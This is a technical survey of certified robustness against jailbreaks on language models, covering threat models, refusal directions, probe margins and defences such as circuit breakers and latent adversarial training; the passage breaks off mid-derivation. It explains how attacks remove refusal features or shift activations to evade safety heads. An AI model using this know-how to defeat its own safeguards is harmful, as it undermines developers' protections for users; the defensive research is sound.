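# Representation margins and certified robustness against activation-space jailbreaks

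## Jailbreaks, activations and what a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a model's input, up to a stated size, can alter the model's decision. Researchers developed such proofs mostly for image classifiers, because an attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image with a change too small for a person to notice. Language models have a comparable weakness. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that make the models comply anyway.

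Harmful and benign requests tend to produce different patterns of numbers inside a language model, and several defences train the model to push these patterns further apart. This separation might make it possible to certify a model against jailbreaks. If an attack of a given size can move a pattern only a short way compared with the gap, then no attack of that size should be able to give a harmful request the pattern of a benign one.

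### From text to activations

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every item in its vocabulary. That vector is the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at every position in the text. An attention block gathers information from that position and the earlier ones and adds the result. A feed-forward block then computes a further update from the vector at that position alone and adds that too. Leaving aside a rescaling step before each block, a layer that receives the vector h computes

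h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. The vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer is an activation. Papers also write "representation", "hidden state" or "latent" for the same thing. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into one score per vocabulary item, converts the scores into probabilities and samples the next token from them. It then appends that token to the text and goes on to the one after.

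Gaperon, a model with the widely used Llama architecture, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). A 100-token prompt therefore produces 409,600 numbers at every layer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the activation at the last position can depend on the whole prompt. This makes it a natural place to look for how the model represents the request as a whole.

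Some defences attach a safety head, a small classifier that takes activations or embeddings and scores a request as harmful or benign. The head can be tiny. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, describes one with about 54,000 parameters that works on the embeddings of a 130-million-parameter model. (That model, Mamba, is not a transformer: it carries information along the text through a recurrence instead of attention.)

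### Refusal and jailbreaks

Developers fine-tune chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that, in each, a single direction in activation space largely controlled refusal. Intervening on this direction could make a model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

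*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) defines a jailbreak as a change to the prompt that makes a model give a harmful response it previously refused to give. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. The attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would refuse into a new prompt, and the jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request, not with the transformed prompt, which may no longer resemble it.

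The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden output or evades the safety head. The rate varies considerably by model. Ball and colleagues tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests and four now-old chat models. One type succeeded on 97% of the requests with Vicuna 13B and on 68% with MPT 7B.

Their study also gives a reason to think of jailbreaks geometrically. They compared each prompt's activations with a direction that separates harmful from harmless questions. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations look less harmful along this direction. But the size of the drop had no clear relationship to how well a jailbreak worked, so it is at best a rough approximation to say that jailbreaks work by moving a prompt from the harmful side to the benign side.

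### Three kinds of attacker

A guarantee only makes sense against a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change, and with what resources. For language models, threat models differ mainly in where in the computation the attacker can intervene.

An outside user of a commercial chatbot can only submit text. Xu and colleagues call an attacker black-box if they see only the model's responses, and white-box if they also have its parameters and gradients. Both may submit ordinary text, but a white-box attacker can choose the text for its effect on the activations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so closed models are not fully protected from this.

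An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can skip the lookup table and feed in any embeddings they choose, which need not correspond to words. Thapliyal's threat model is a bounded version of this attack, in which the attacker may shift each coordinate of every token's embedding by at most a fixed amount, δ.

The third attacker edits the model's activations partway through its computation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents that a model processes, calls this attacker a "latent adversary" and lets it add a vector to the activation at a chosen layer.

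An attacker normally needs the weights to set embeddings or edit activations. Closed models may let customers fine-tune through the provider's interface, whereas open-weight models allow unrestricted changes to weights and activations, as *TamperBench* (2026) notes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore act as any of the three attackers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, stress that such a person can also trivially switch off external filters and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Nobody, including the developer, can reliably stop the use of existing copies, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when that paper was written.

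An attacker who holds the weights but makes only small edits to the activations is worth studying mainly because this attacker can stand in for someone who types text. Every prompt produces embeddings, which produce activations. A proof that covers every activation in a region therefore also covers every prompt whose activation falls in that region, including prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

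### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has three parts: a set of perturbations, a property that holds throughout the set, and a degree of certainty.

The set is most often a ball, which contains every point within some distance ε of the original input or activation. The size of a perturbation depends on how distance is measured. If an attacker changes each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 under the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. It has size 0.64 under the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean distance, because the square root of 4,096 is 64. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) counts how many tokens differ between two prompts of the same length, while some other work counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Radii measured in these different ways cannot be compared with one another.

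The set can have a shape other than a ball. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) draws boxes around the activations of known harmful prompts and checks whether a classifier flags every point inside.

The certified property is usually that a classifier's decision stays the same. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, expresses this as finding the smallest difference, anywhere in the ball, between the classifier's score for the correct class and its score for a rival class. If this minimum is above zero for every rival, no perturbation in the ball changes the decision. Thapliyal's definition for a safety head is similar. A harmful prompt is certified at radius δ if the lowest score the attacker can reach still counts as harmful. This certifies only the head's decision, not what the language model would go on to write.

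A deterministic certificate holds without exception, while a probabilistic one may be wrong with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%. In Li and colleagues' definition, that probability comes from randomness in the verification method. Kezins and colleagues use "probabilistic" differently. Their 80% certificate for a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B means that 80% of a modelled distribution of harmful activations scores above the threshold. An attacker could exploit the remaining 20%, which scores too low.

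A proof may also rest on an assumption about the attacks. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt and pools the model's answers. Its original certificate assumed that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and replaced it with a probabilistic one.

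### Radius, soundness and looseness

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which a certificate holds at a given input. It varies between inputs, so researchers often report the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifiably at a chosen radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. With the best setting for each radius, the method correctly and certifiably classified 49% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

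To illustrate the other terms, suppose the smallest perturbation that can flip a safety head's decision on some prompt has size 5.

- A method that certifies every perturbation smaller than 5 is exact.
- A method that certifies a radius of 2 is sound, since everything it certifies is true, but loose, since it misses part of the safe region.
- A method that certifies a radius of 6 is unsound. Its "proof" is false.
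- A method that cannot certify any radius of practical use is vacuous, even though it may be perfectly sound.

A method usually gives vacuous results when it overestimates how far a perturbation can spread through the network. The computed range of possible scores then includes both "harmful" and "benign" scores, so the method cannot certify anything.

Loose bounds are hard to avoid. Li and colleagues call a method complete if a successful attack exists whenever the method fails to certify an input. Complete verification is NP-complete for standard networks, so it is impractical at ordinary network sizes. Researchers mostly use incomplete methods, which scale better but give looser bounds. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may just be too weak, and the result doesn't show which.

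### How a certificate differs from a low attack success rate

Developers normally test defences by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break the model. According to Kezins and colleagues, this establishes only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". For example, a standard attack had a reported success rate of 0% against JBShield, a defence that detects jailbreaks from a model's activations. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded up to 53.4% of the time.

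Good test accuracy does not guarantee robustness. The Llama-based classifier of Kezins and colleagues labelled 98.5% of 200 test records correctly, but the boxes around known harmful activations still contained points it would classify as benign. Even some of the harmful prompts used to draw the boxes scored below the threshold for being flagged as harmful.

Attacks and certificates complement each other because attacks bound the true robustness from above and certificates bound it from below. In the made-up example, a successful attack with a perturbation of size 7 shows that the smallest perturbation that flips the decision is at most 7, and a certificate of radius 2 shows that it is at least 2. The true value is 5, and better attacks and tighter proofs would bring the bounds closer to it.

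Unlike testing, the certificate guarantees robustness against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if they fall within the stated set. An attacker who rewrites the whole prompt may land far outside the certified ball, and the attack success rate measured on real jailbreaks would then be more informative.

### From margin to guarantee in five premises

An input's representation margin is the distance from its activation to the boundary between harmful and benign. A wide margin guarantees robustness against jailbreaks only if all of the following premises hold.

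1. At some layer, a boundary separates harmful activations from benign ones, and the activation of the harmful request lies at a distance m, its margin, from that boundary.
2. The attack moves this activation by a bounded amount.
3. The defender can compute an upper limit on that amount, and the limit is smaller than m.
4. The set of perturbations for which the limit holds contains the attacks that people really use.
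5. If the activation stays on the harmful side, the model does not help with the request.

Premises 1 to 3 are the mathematical part of the argument. A point at distance m from a boundary cannot cross it by moving less than m. *Beyond Over-Refusal* applies this to an attacker who edits the activation directly, and concludes that training which widens the margin also enlarges the radius within which the attack must fail. If the attacker changes the text or the embeddings instead, the defender also has to work out how far a change at the input can move the activation many layers later. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains one standard approach, which divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can multiply a distance.

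Premise 4 is a factual claim about attackers, and no property of the network can establish it. Premise 5 is about what the system does after it detects harm. If a safety head blocks every request it flags, the premise holds by design as long as the head stays in place. If the defence relies on the model's own refusals, the premise needs evidence, because recognizing harm and refusing are different computations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found its signal for harm in the middle layers. The change that produces a refusal grew towards the late layers and was almost perpendicular to the harm signal.

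## What the gap between harmful and benign activations is and how it is widened

Researchers use at least five quantities to measure the separation between harmful and benign activations, and some of these can increase while the margin shrinks.

### Five measures of separation

The simplest safety head is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request as harmful if w·h + b is above zero, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The points at which this score equals zero form a hyperplane, the high-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane, and w points straight away from it towards the harmful side. The signed distance from h to the hyperplane is

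(w·h + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. For a harmful request, this is the representation margin. It is negative if the probe mistakes the request for a benign one. A guarantee that covers a whole set of harmful requests depends on the smallest margin in the set.

The centroid gap is the distance between the average harmful and the average benign activation. It is easy to compute, and some papers define separation as this distance. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a filter that works on prompt vectors from a separate encoder, expresses its condition for reliable classification as a minimum distance between the two means. But the centroid gap doesn't measure how widely the individual points scatter. The Fisher ratio accounts for this scatter by dividing the squared gap along some direction by the sum of the two groups' variances along that direction.

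Probe accuracy is the share of activations on the correct side of the boundary. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Neither measure depends on how far a point lies from the boundary.

Finally, the harmful activations might fill a bounded region rather than one side of a hyperplane. If the region is a ball with centre c and radius R, the margin of an activation h inside it is R − ‖h − c‖, its distance to the edge. An attacker could then move the activation out of the region in any direction.

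A small example shows how much these measures can differ. It uses three harmful and three benign activations, measured along the direction perpendicular to a boundary at zero.

| | Harmful | Benign | Centroid gap | Smallest margin | Fisher ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | −1, −2, −3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 100% |
| Spread out | 0.5, 4, 7.5 | −0.5, −4, −7.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 100% |
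| Multiplied by ten | 10, 20, 30 | −10, −20, −30 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 100% |

Spreading the points out doubles the centroid gap and halves the smallest margin, because the outlying points pull the averages apart while the nearest points move inwards. The Fisher ratio falls, and probe accuracy stays the same. An attack that shifts activations by 0.8 would fail on every harmful request in the first row but succeed on one in the second.

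Multiplying every activation by ten raises the smallest margin from 1 to 10. It also multiplies every movement that a change of wording causes, so a change that shifted an activation by 0.8 now shifts it by 8. If the next layer divides by ten, the model's output does not change. Only an attacker who edits activations directly within a fixed limit seems weaker, and only because the limit is still in the old units. A margin therefore has to be compared with something else, such as the typical length of an activation or the distance that an attack of a given size can move it.

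### Whether a boundary exists

Linear probe results suggest that a boundary exists for most requests. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained probes on 3,600 samples and tested them on 400 others, and accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted separate probes for subcategories of harm, with a mean accuracy of about 90% and a mean AUROC of about 0.97. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found accuracies above 98% across three model families when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

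In the largest study of the geometry, *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) found instead that harmful and benign activations overlap in most of the 32 layers of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with no clear linear boundary between them. They recorded last-token activations for 32,507 prompts: 20,000 benign, 8,556 harmful and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. They attribute earlier reports of clean separation to small samples. When they repeated one such analysis with its original 100 samples per type, a straight line separated harmful from benign, but with 5,000 samples of each it no longer did.

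Both sets of findings can be right, for several reasons.

Gao and colleagues judged the overlap from two-dimensional plots and fitted no linear classifier to the full activations. They made the plots with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. If harm accounts for only a small part of the differences between prompts, it will not be visible in such a plot. Similarly, two stacked sheets of paper overlap completely when viewed from above, even though a flat plane separates them. The plots are therefore weak evidence against a linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions.

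The criticism of small samples is sound, though, and learning theory supports it. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, point out that linear classifiers in D dimensions have a VC dimension of D + 1, so they can split some set of D + 1 points in every possible way. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a hyperplane can almost always split 200 points perfectly even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new prompts is informative. Teo and colleagues also show that the capacity of linear classifiers to fit random labels grows no faster than √(D/N), where N is the number of samples. Going from 200 samples to the 28,556 harmful and benign prompts of Gao and colleagues cuts this bound by a factor of about 12.

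For a fixed boundary, adding harmful prompts to a set can reveal exceptions that lower its smallest margin, but it can never raise that margin. Accuracy may hardly change. The probe results also allow for overlap between harmful and benign activations. An AUROC of 0.97 means that the probe ranks 3% of random harmful-benign pairs in the wrong order, and 93% accuracy means that about one activation in 14 is on the wrong side of the boundary.

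It is also unclear whether the boundary a probe finds reflects harm. Wang and colleagues tested probes on datasets outside the training data. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B that scored 99.4% on familiar datasets recognized only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used test set. On familiar data, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%, nearly as well as the probes. Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign. Paraphrasing the prompts to remove the typical phrasing as well raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned largely how people phrase requests in harmful datasets.

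*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar problem in another version of Vicuna-7B. A probe in a middle layer separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but a probe in an early layer was better at telling two harmless datasets apart than at detecting harm. Gao and colleagues took their benign prompts from one dataset and their harmful prompts from several. This mixture of styles may weaken the shortcuts that make smaller datasets easy to separate.

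Most of the separation between harmful and benign activations exists before safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fitted probes to three base models, which had no refusal training, and to the chat models built from them. The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models.

Premise 1 therefore holds for most prompts from familiar datasets, at middle and late layers, and fails for the rest. No single positive m holds for every harmful request, so a certificate has to apply to individual prompts. A harmful prompt in an unfamiliar style may be on the wrong side of the boundary even without an attack.

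### What a random shift measures

Gao and colleagues propose replacing the hyperplane with a closed "safety boundary" around the harmful activations. The model detects harm and refuses when activations fall inside this boundary. Jailbreaks succeed by moving activations out of it, though not necessarily towards the benign ones.

Gao and colleagues estimated the distance to this boundary by shifting a harmful request's activation at one layer by a distance r in a random direction and checking whether the model still refused. Without a shift, it refused more than 99% of the time. The refusal rate fell as r increased, with the sharpest drop at layer 0 between r = 10 and r = 20. They call the distance at which the rate falls fastest the "most vulnerable distance". This distance increases with depth, which they take to mean that the region is larger in deeper layers.

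An attacker, however, can choose the direction. If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in 4,096-dimensional space, its component along any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random shift of length 10 to 20 therefore moves the activation only about 0.16 to 0.31 along the direction that matters most. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a flat boundary in d dimensions, the random noise needed to change a decision is on the order of √d times the distance to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a 2,500-dimensional example in which a linear classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial change.

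Even partial control helps the attacker a lot. If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m), according to Fawzi and colleagues. When m is 1% of d, the factor is 10 instead of 64. If a random shift of 10 to 20 just reaches a flat boundary, this attacker would need a shift of about 1.6 to 3.1.

The theorem extends to curved boundaries only if they curve very gently. At the centre of a ball, for example, the edge is equally far away in every direction, so the distance in a random direction equals the worst-case distance. The random-shift results are therefore consistent with a worst-case margin of either 0.2 or 20, depending on the shape of the boundary, which the experiment does not determine.

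Other evidence suggests that direction matters a great deal. Arditi and colleagues could control refusal through a single direction. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) compares a "refusal feature", the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation, with the average shift that successful jailbreaks cause. All four attacks tested shifted activations against the refusal feature far more than chance would predict. Resetting the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests sharply reduced attack success rates. If this direction dominates, the worst-case margin is probably much closer to 0.2 than to 20.

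The measurement has other weaknesses. Gao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a garbled answer without such a phrase counts as a successful attack. In one of their examples, the model refused at a shift of 5, complied at 30, refused again at 80 and complied at 100, which doesn't fit crossing the boundary only once. They also do not divide the shift by the typical size of activations at each layer. If activations are larger in deeper layers, the most vulnerable distance would grow with depth even if the boundary were no harder to reach, as in the example of multiplying by ten.

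### What the defences optimize

The defences below change various quantities related to the margin of premise 1, but none computes that margin and maximizes its smallest value. Only some take a worst case into account.

| Method | Quantity it changes | Worst case it considers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | Angle between a harmful activation before and after training | None |
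| Triplet loss | Distances to the old activation and to the harmful average | In one version, harmful activations that a trained attack module finds |
| CoSENT loss | Similarity within and across the two groups | Roughly, the worst pairs in a training batch |
| Activation boundary defence | Distance of selected coordinates from a mean | Any input, at the selected coordinates |
| AlphaSteer | Centroid gap | None |
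| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Probability of a refusal without the refusal feature | One direction |
| Latent adversarial training | Probability of a refusal under bounded edits | The worst edit that a gradient search finds |

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations during harmful output no longer resemble the original ones. For every training text they compute the activation h_old in a frozen copy of the original model and h_new in the model under training. The training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

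rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

retain loss (benign text) = ‖h_old − h_new‖

The cosine is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Once they are perpendicular, the rerouting loss is zero and no longer moves them apart. During training, the weight of the rerouting loss falls from α to α/2, while the weight of the retain loss rises from 0 to α/2.

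The cosine ignores length, so the model cannot lower the rerouting loss by scaling up its activations. But a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to h_old, and the loss is the same for all of them. It contains no term for the distance to benign activations, so rerouting could even move a harmful activation closer to them. Circuit breakers also act mainly on the model's answers. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from part of the training data and kept only the answers, to reach the activations that occur after refusal has failed. A wider gap at the last token of the request, where most probes are applied, is at most a side effect.

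Their results were still strong. Across nine attacks and a no-attack condition, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. For Llama, the success rate of an attack on its embeddings fell from 80.4% to 9.6%, and that of an attack on its activations fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. Later attackers were considerably more successful against the same defence.

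### Contrastive and triplet losses

A contrastive loss pulls similar items together and pushes dissimilar ones apart, so it comes closer to optimizing separation directly. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, show that the circuit-breaker loss is a simple member of this family, one that doesn't push harmful activations away from benign ones. They propose a triplet loss, which compares two distances from the same point. Let c be the average of the new harmful activations in a training batch, and let d be a distance:

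harmful loss = max(0, d(h_new, c) − d(h_new, h_old) + m_h)

benign loss = max(0, d(b_new, b_old) − d(b_new, c) + m_b)

The harmful loss pulls each harmful activation towards the harmful average and away from its old position. The benign loss keeps each benign activation near its old position and away from the harmful average. Another term keeps the model's output probabilities on benign prompts close to the original ones.

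The constants m_h and m_b are called margins in this literature, but they are not representation margins. Once the benign loss is zero, every benign activation in the batch is at least m_b away from c. Harmful activations have no such limit and may lie far from c, as long as they have moved even further from their old positions. If both constants are 1, a harmful activation that has moved by 6 and a benign activation that hasn't moved both have zero loss at distance 5 from c, so the two could be at the same point.

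Simko and colleagues partly address this by searching for difficult cases. They insert a small network at a random layer, train it to shift activations so that the model produces harmful answers, and add the shifted activations to the harmful examples. This widens the gap at the narrow places found by the search, though a narrower place could still exist elsewhere.

Simko and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with embedding attacks on 41 harmful requests and counted the most successful of six attack settings for each request. The success rate was 90% for the original model, 29% with circuit breakers, 12% with the triplet loss and 5% with the difficult cases added, as measured by the StrongREJECT judge, a model that scores how harmful an answer is. The last figure was 76% when measured by the HarmBench judge. Simko and colleagues think that the HarmBench judge relies too heavily on the first words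 of an answer and often counts incoherent text as harmful. They may well be right, but a fifteenfold difference between judges makes the 5% figure hard to interpret. The success rate of a white-box text attack, measured by the HarmBench judge, fell from 14% with circuit breakers to 0% with the triplet loss.

Their paper also describes a difficulty with RepBend, a related defence that rewards a larger Euclidean distance between old and new harmful activations. This loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by moving the new activations further away, and developers have to choose when to stop. The triplet loss prevents this by taking the maximum with zero, which gives it a lower limit.

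Other contrastive methods use similarity instead of distance. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains a separate sentence encoder with the CoSENT loss:

log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)])

Here s_p is the cosine similarity of two prompts from the same group, s_n is the similarity of a harmful and a benign prompt, and the sum runs over all combinations of such pairs in a batch. For large λ, the largest difference s_n − s_p dominates the sum and the loss is close to λ times that difference, which makes it more sensitive to exceptions than a loss based on averages. But this worst case covers only the training prompts in a batch, not every prompt an attacker might submit. Since the encoder is separate from the language model, a wide gap inside the encoder can protect only a safety head that reads it.

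*SafeInt* (2025) changes the language model's activations while it runs. Its contrastive loss trains the intervention to move jailbreak activations towards those of plainly unsafe requests, and away from both safe requests and their own original positions. *SafeInt* adds this loss to an ordinary classifier because, with limited training data, the classifier's boundary may differ from the boundary that governs the model's behaviour. The same concern applies to every margin measured with a probe.

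### Defences that change activations at run time

The activation boundary defence of Gao and colleagues involves no retraining. At a few layers, it replaces selected coordinates x of the activation with

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is a mean that they computed from 400 harmful requests, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. However extreme x is, x′ lies within α of μ. An automated search chooses the layers, the share of coordinates to change, and the values of α and β. For Vicuna-7B it mainly selected layers 5 and 12.

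Gao and colleagues intend the update to leave values near the mean almost unchanged. That requires αβ = 1, because the function's slope at μ is αβ. Their search starts from α = 1 and β = 0.5, which would halve even small deviations from the mean.

Among these methods, this is the only one that limits activations for every possible input, so it provides a worst-case bound. The bound limits the size of the activation but not which side of the boundary it falls on. It also allows large movements. If α is 1 and the defence changes all 4,096 coordinates, the activation can still end up at a Euclidean distance of 64 from the centre. The formula has no term that separates harmful from benign activations.

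Gao and colleagues checked whether the defence keeps jailbreaks inside the safety boundary by drawing a ball enclosing 80% of the harmful activations. The defence raised the share of jailbreak activations inside the ball from under 40% to 100%. This is roughly what one would expect whether or not the model then detects the harm, because the update squeezes activations towards a fixed centre.

The refusal rates are more informative, and they vary widely. The paper's main result is an average defence success rate of over 98%. This is consistent with the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused 92% to 100% of requests under each attack with the defence, but already refused at least half without it. Vicuna-7B is a harder test. Its refusal rate rose from 4% to 100% against GCG, a white-box text attack, from 30% to 76% against PAIR, a black-box one, and from 6% to 44% against AutoDAN, another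 automated text attack. In a larger test on 520 requests, the refusal rate averaged 86.5% but was only 20.8% against AutoDAN. The defence did not reduce the quality of Vicuna's answers to ordinary questions, and their average score rose slightly, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, widen the centroid gap at run time. They add a vector to each activation:

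h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ is the product of two matrices. The first removes the part of an activation h that lies in the directions benign activations occupy, so Δh is nearly zero for benign prompts. The second, fitted by least squares on malicious prompts, maps what is left to a fixed refusal vector r. Malicious activations therefore move by about λr, while benign ones barely move. Sheng and colleagues report that this method induced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across a range of jailbreaks and preserved most of the model's general ability.

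A least-squares fit minimizes average error, so it does not guarantee the full shift for any particular prompt. A malicious activation is the sum of a part in the benign directions and a remainder e. In the formula, the first part contributes almost nothing, so the shift is about λΔe, which shrinks as e does. The method therefore widens the margin least for harmful prompts whose activations most resemble benign ones, where a wider margin is most needed.

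### Training against perturbed activations

Adversarial training takes a different approach. Instead of moving activations apart, it perturbs them during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Yu and colleagues state the ideal version of the objective:

maximize over the model's parameters: the average over harmful requests of [ the minimum over all allowed edits δ of the safety score at h + δ ]

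The safety score compares how likely the model is to refuse with how likely it is to comply. If the allowed edits are all those up to length ε, the inner minimum is a worst case over a ball of radius ε. This is the closest any of these papers comes to the robustness a certificate describes, although the objective still averages over requests.

Yu and colleagues avoid the compute-intensive inner search by always using the same kind of edit. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from the activations of a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It recalculates the feature every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The refusal feature is the vector between the two centroids, so ReFAT makes refusal less dependent on the centroid gap rather than trying to widen it.

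To justify the shortcut, they compared the refusal feature with 99 random vectors of the same length. Features from the last few layers reduced the safety score about as much as the most damaging random vector, or more. This is a lenient test in 4,096 dimensions, because the most damaging of 99 random vectors typically has a component of only about 0.04 along the worst direction. If the safety score is roughly linear for small edits, a vector with a component of 0.1 would nearly always reduce the score more than all 99 and still be far from the worst case.

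ReFAT reduced the success rate of GCG against Llama-3-8B from 27.1% to 13.3%, and that of PAIR from 29.9% to 11.5%. When the attacker removed the refusal feature directly, the rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4%. The training needs only 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning and no additional backward passes. Yu and colleagues also show that a single direction computed from English instructions falls short against some attacks, including ones that led the model to answer in Italian or in slang, far from those instructions.

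*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea by removing the feature only in the dimensions where the difference between harmful and harmless requests varies least from pair to pair. This criterion is like a Fisher ratio without the numerator, so it favours consistency but would also select a dimension that barely responds to any prompt. The method does use signed distance to a hyperplane, but to correct a side effect of adversarial training, which makes models refuse some harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. It moves the activations of such requests by the shortest distance that brings them onto the harmless side.

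Latent adversarial training keeps the inner search. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

1. Find an edit δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible.
2. Update the model so that it refuses despite this edit.

They find δ by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the edit back whenever it exceeds the limit. In their jailbreak experiments, they edited the activations of the prompt's tokens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer, and combined this with similar training on embeddings. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, that of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, and that of an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer from 48.8% to 6.8%. Accuracy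 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. In experiments on Llama-2, the method mostly matched or beat an earlier form of adversarial training that needed over 700 times as many passes through the model.

If the search always found the worst edit and the model still refused, then no edit of length ε at those layers could produce the harmful answer. The margin for that request would be at least ε, measured to the boundary of the model's actual behaviour rather than to a probe's boundary. But gradient descent may miss the worst edit, so its failure to find a successful edit doesn't prove that none exists. A fixed ε also has the problem from the scaling example, because enlarging the model's activations can make an edit of length ε less disruptive without making the model any harder to attack through text.

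Yu and colleagues tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. With the refusal feature removed, the model still gave harmful answers to 45% of requests, compared with 53% for the original model. Removing the feature may well change the activations by more than ε, in which case the training never covered it.

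## Exact guarantees when the attacker edits the layer being read

If the attacker edits the same activation that a linear safety head reads, a few lines of algebra give the shortest edit that changes the head's decision. The length of that edit is the representation margin, so the margin is the certified radius. Latent adversarial training, by contrast, has to search for the worst edit and may miss it.

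### The radius of a linear head

A linear head flags an activation h when its score s = w·h + b is above zero. The constant b can absorb any other threshold. The attacker adds an edit δ to a flagged activation, which gives the new score

w·(h + δ) + b = s + w·δ

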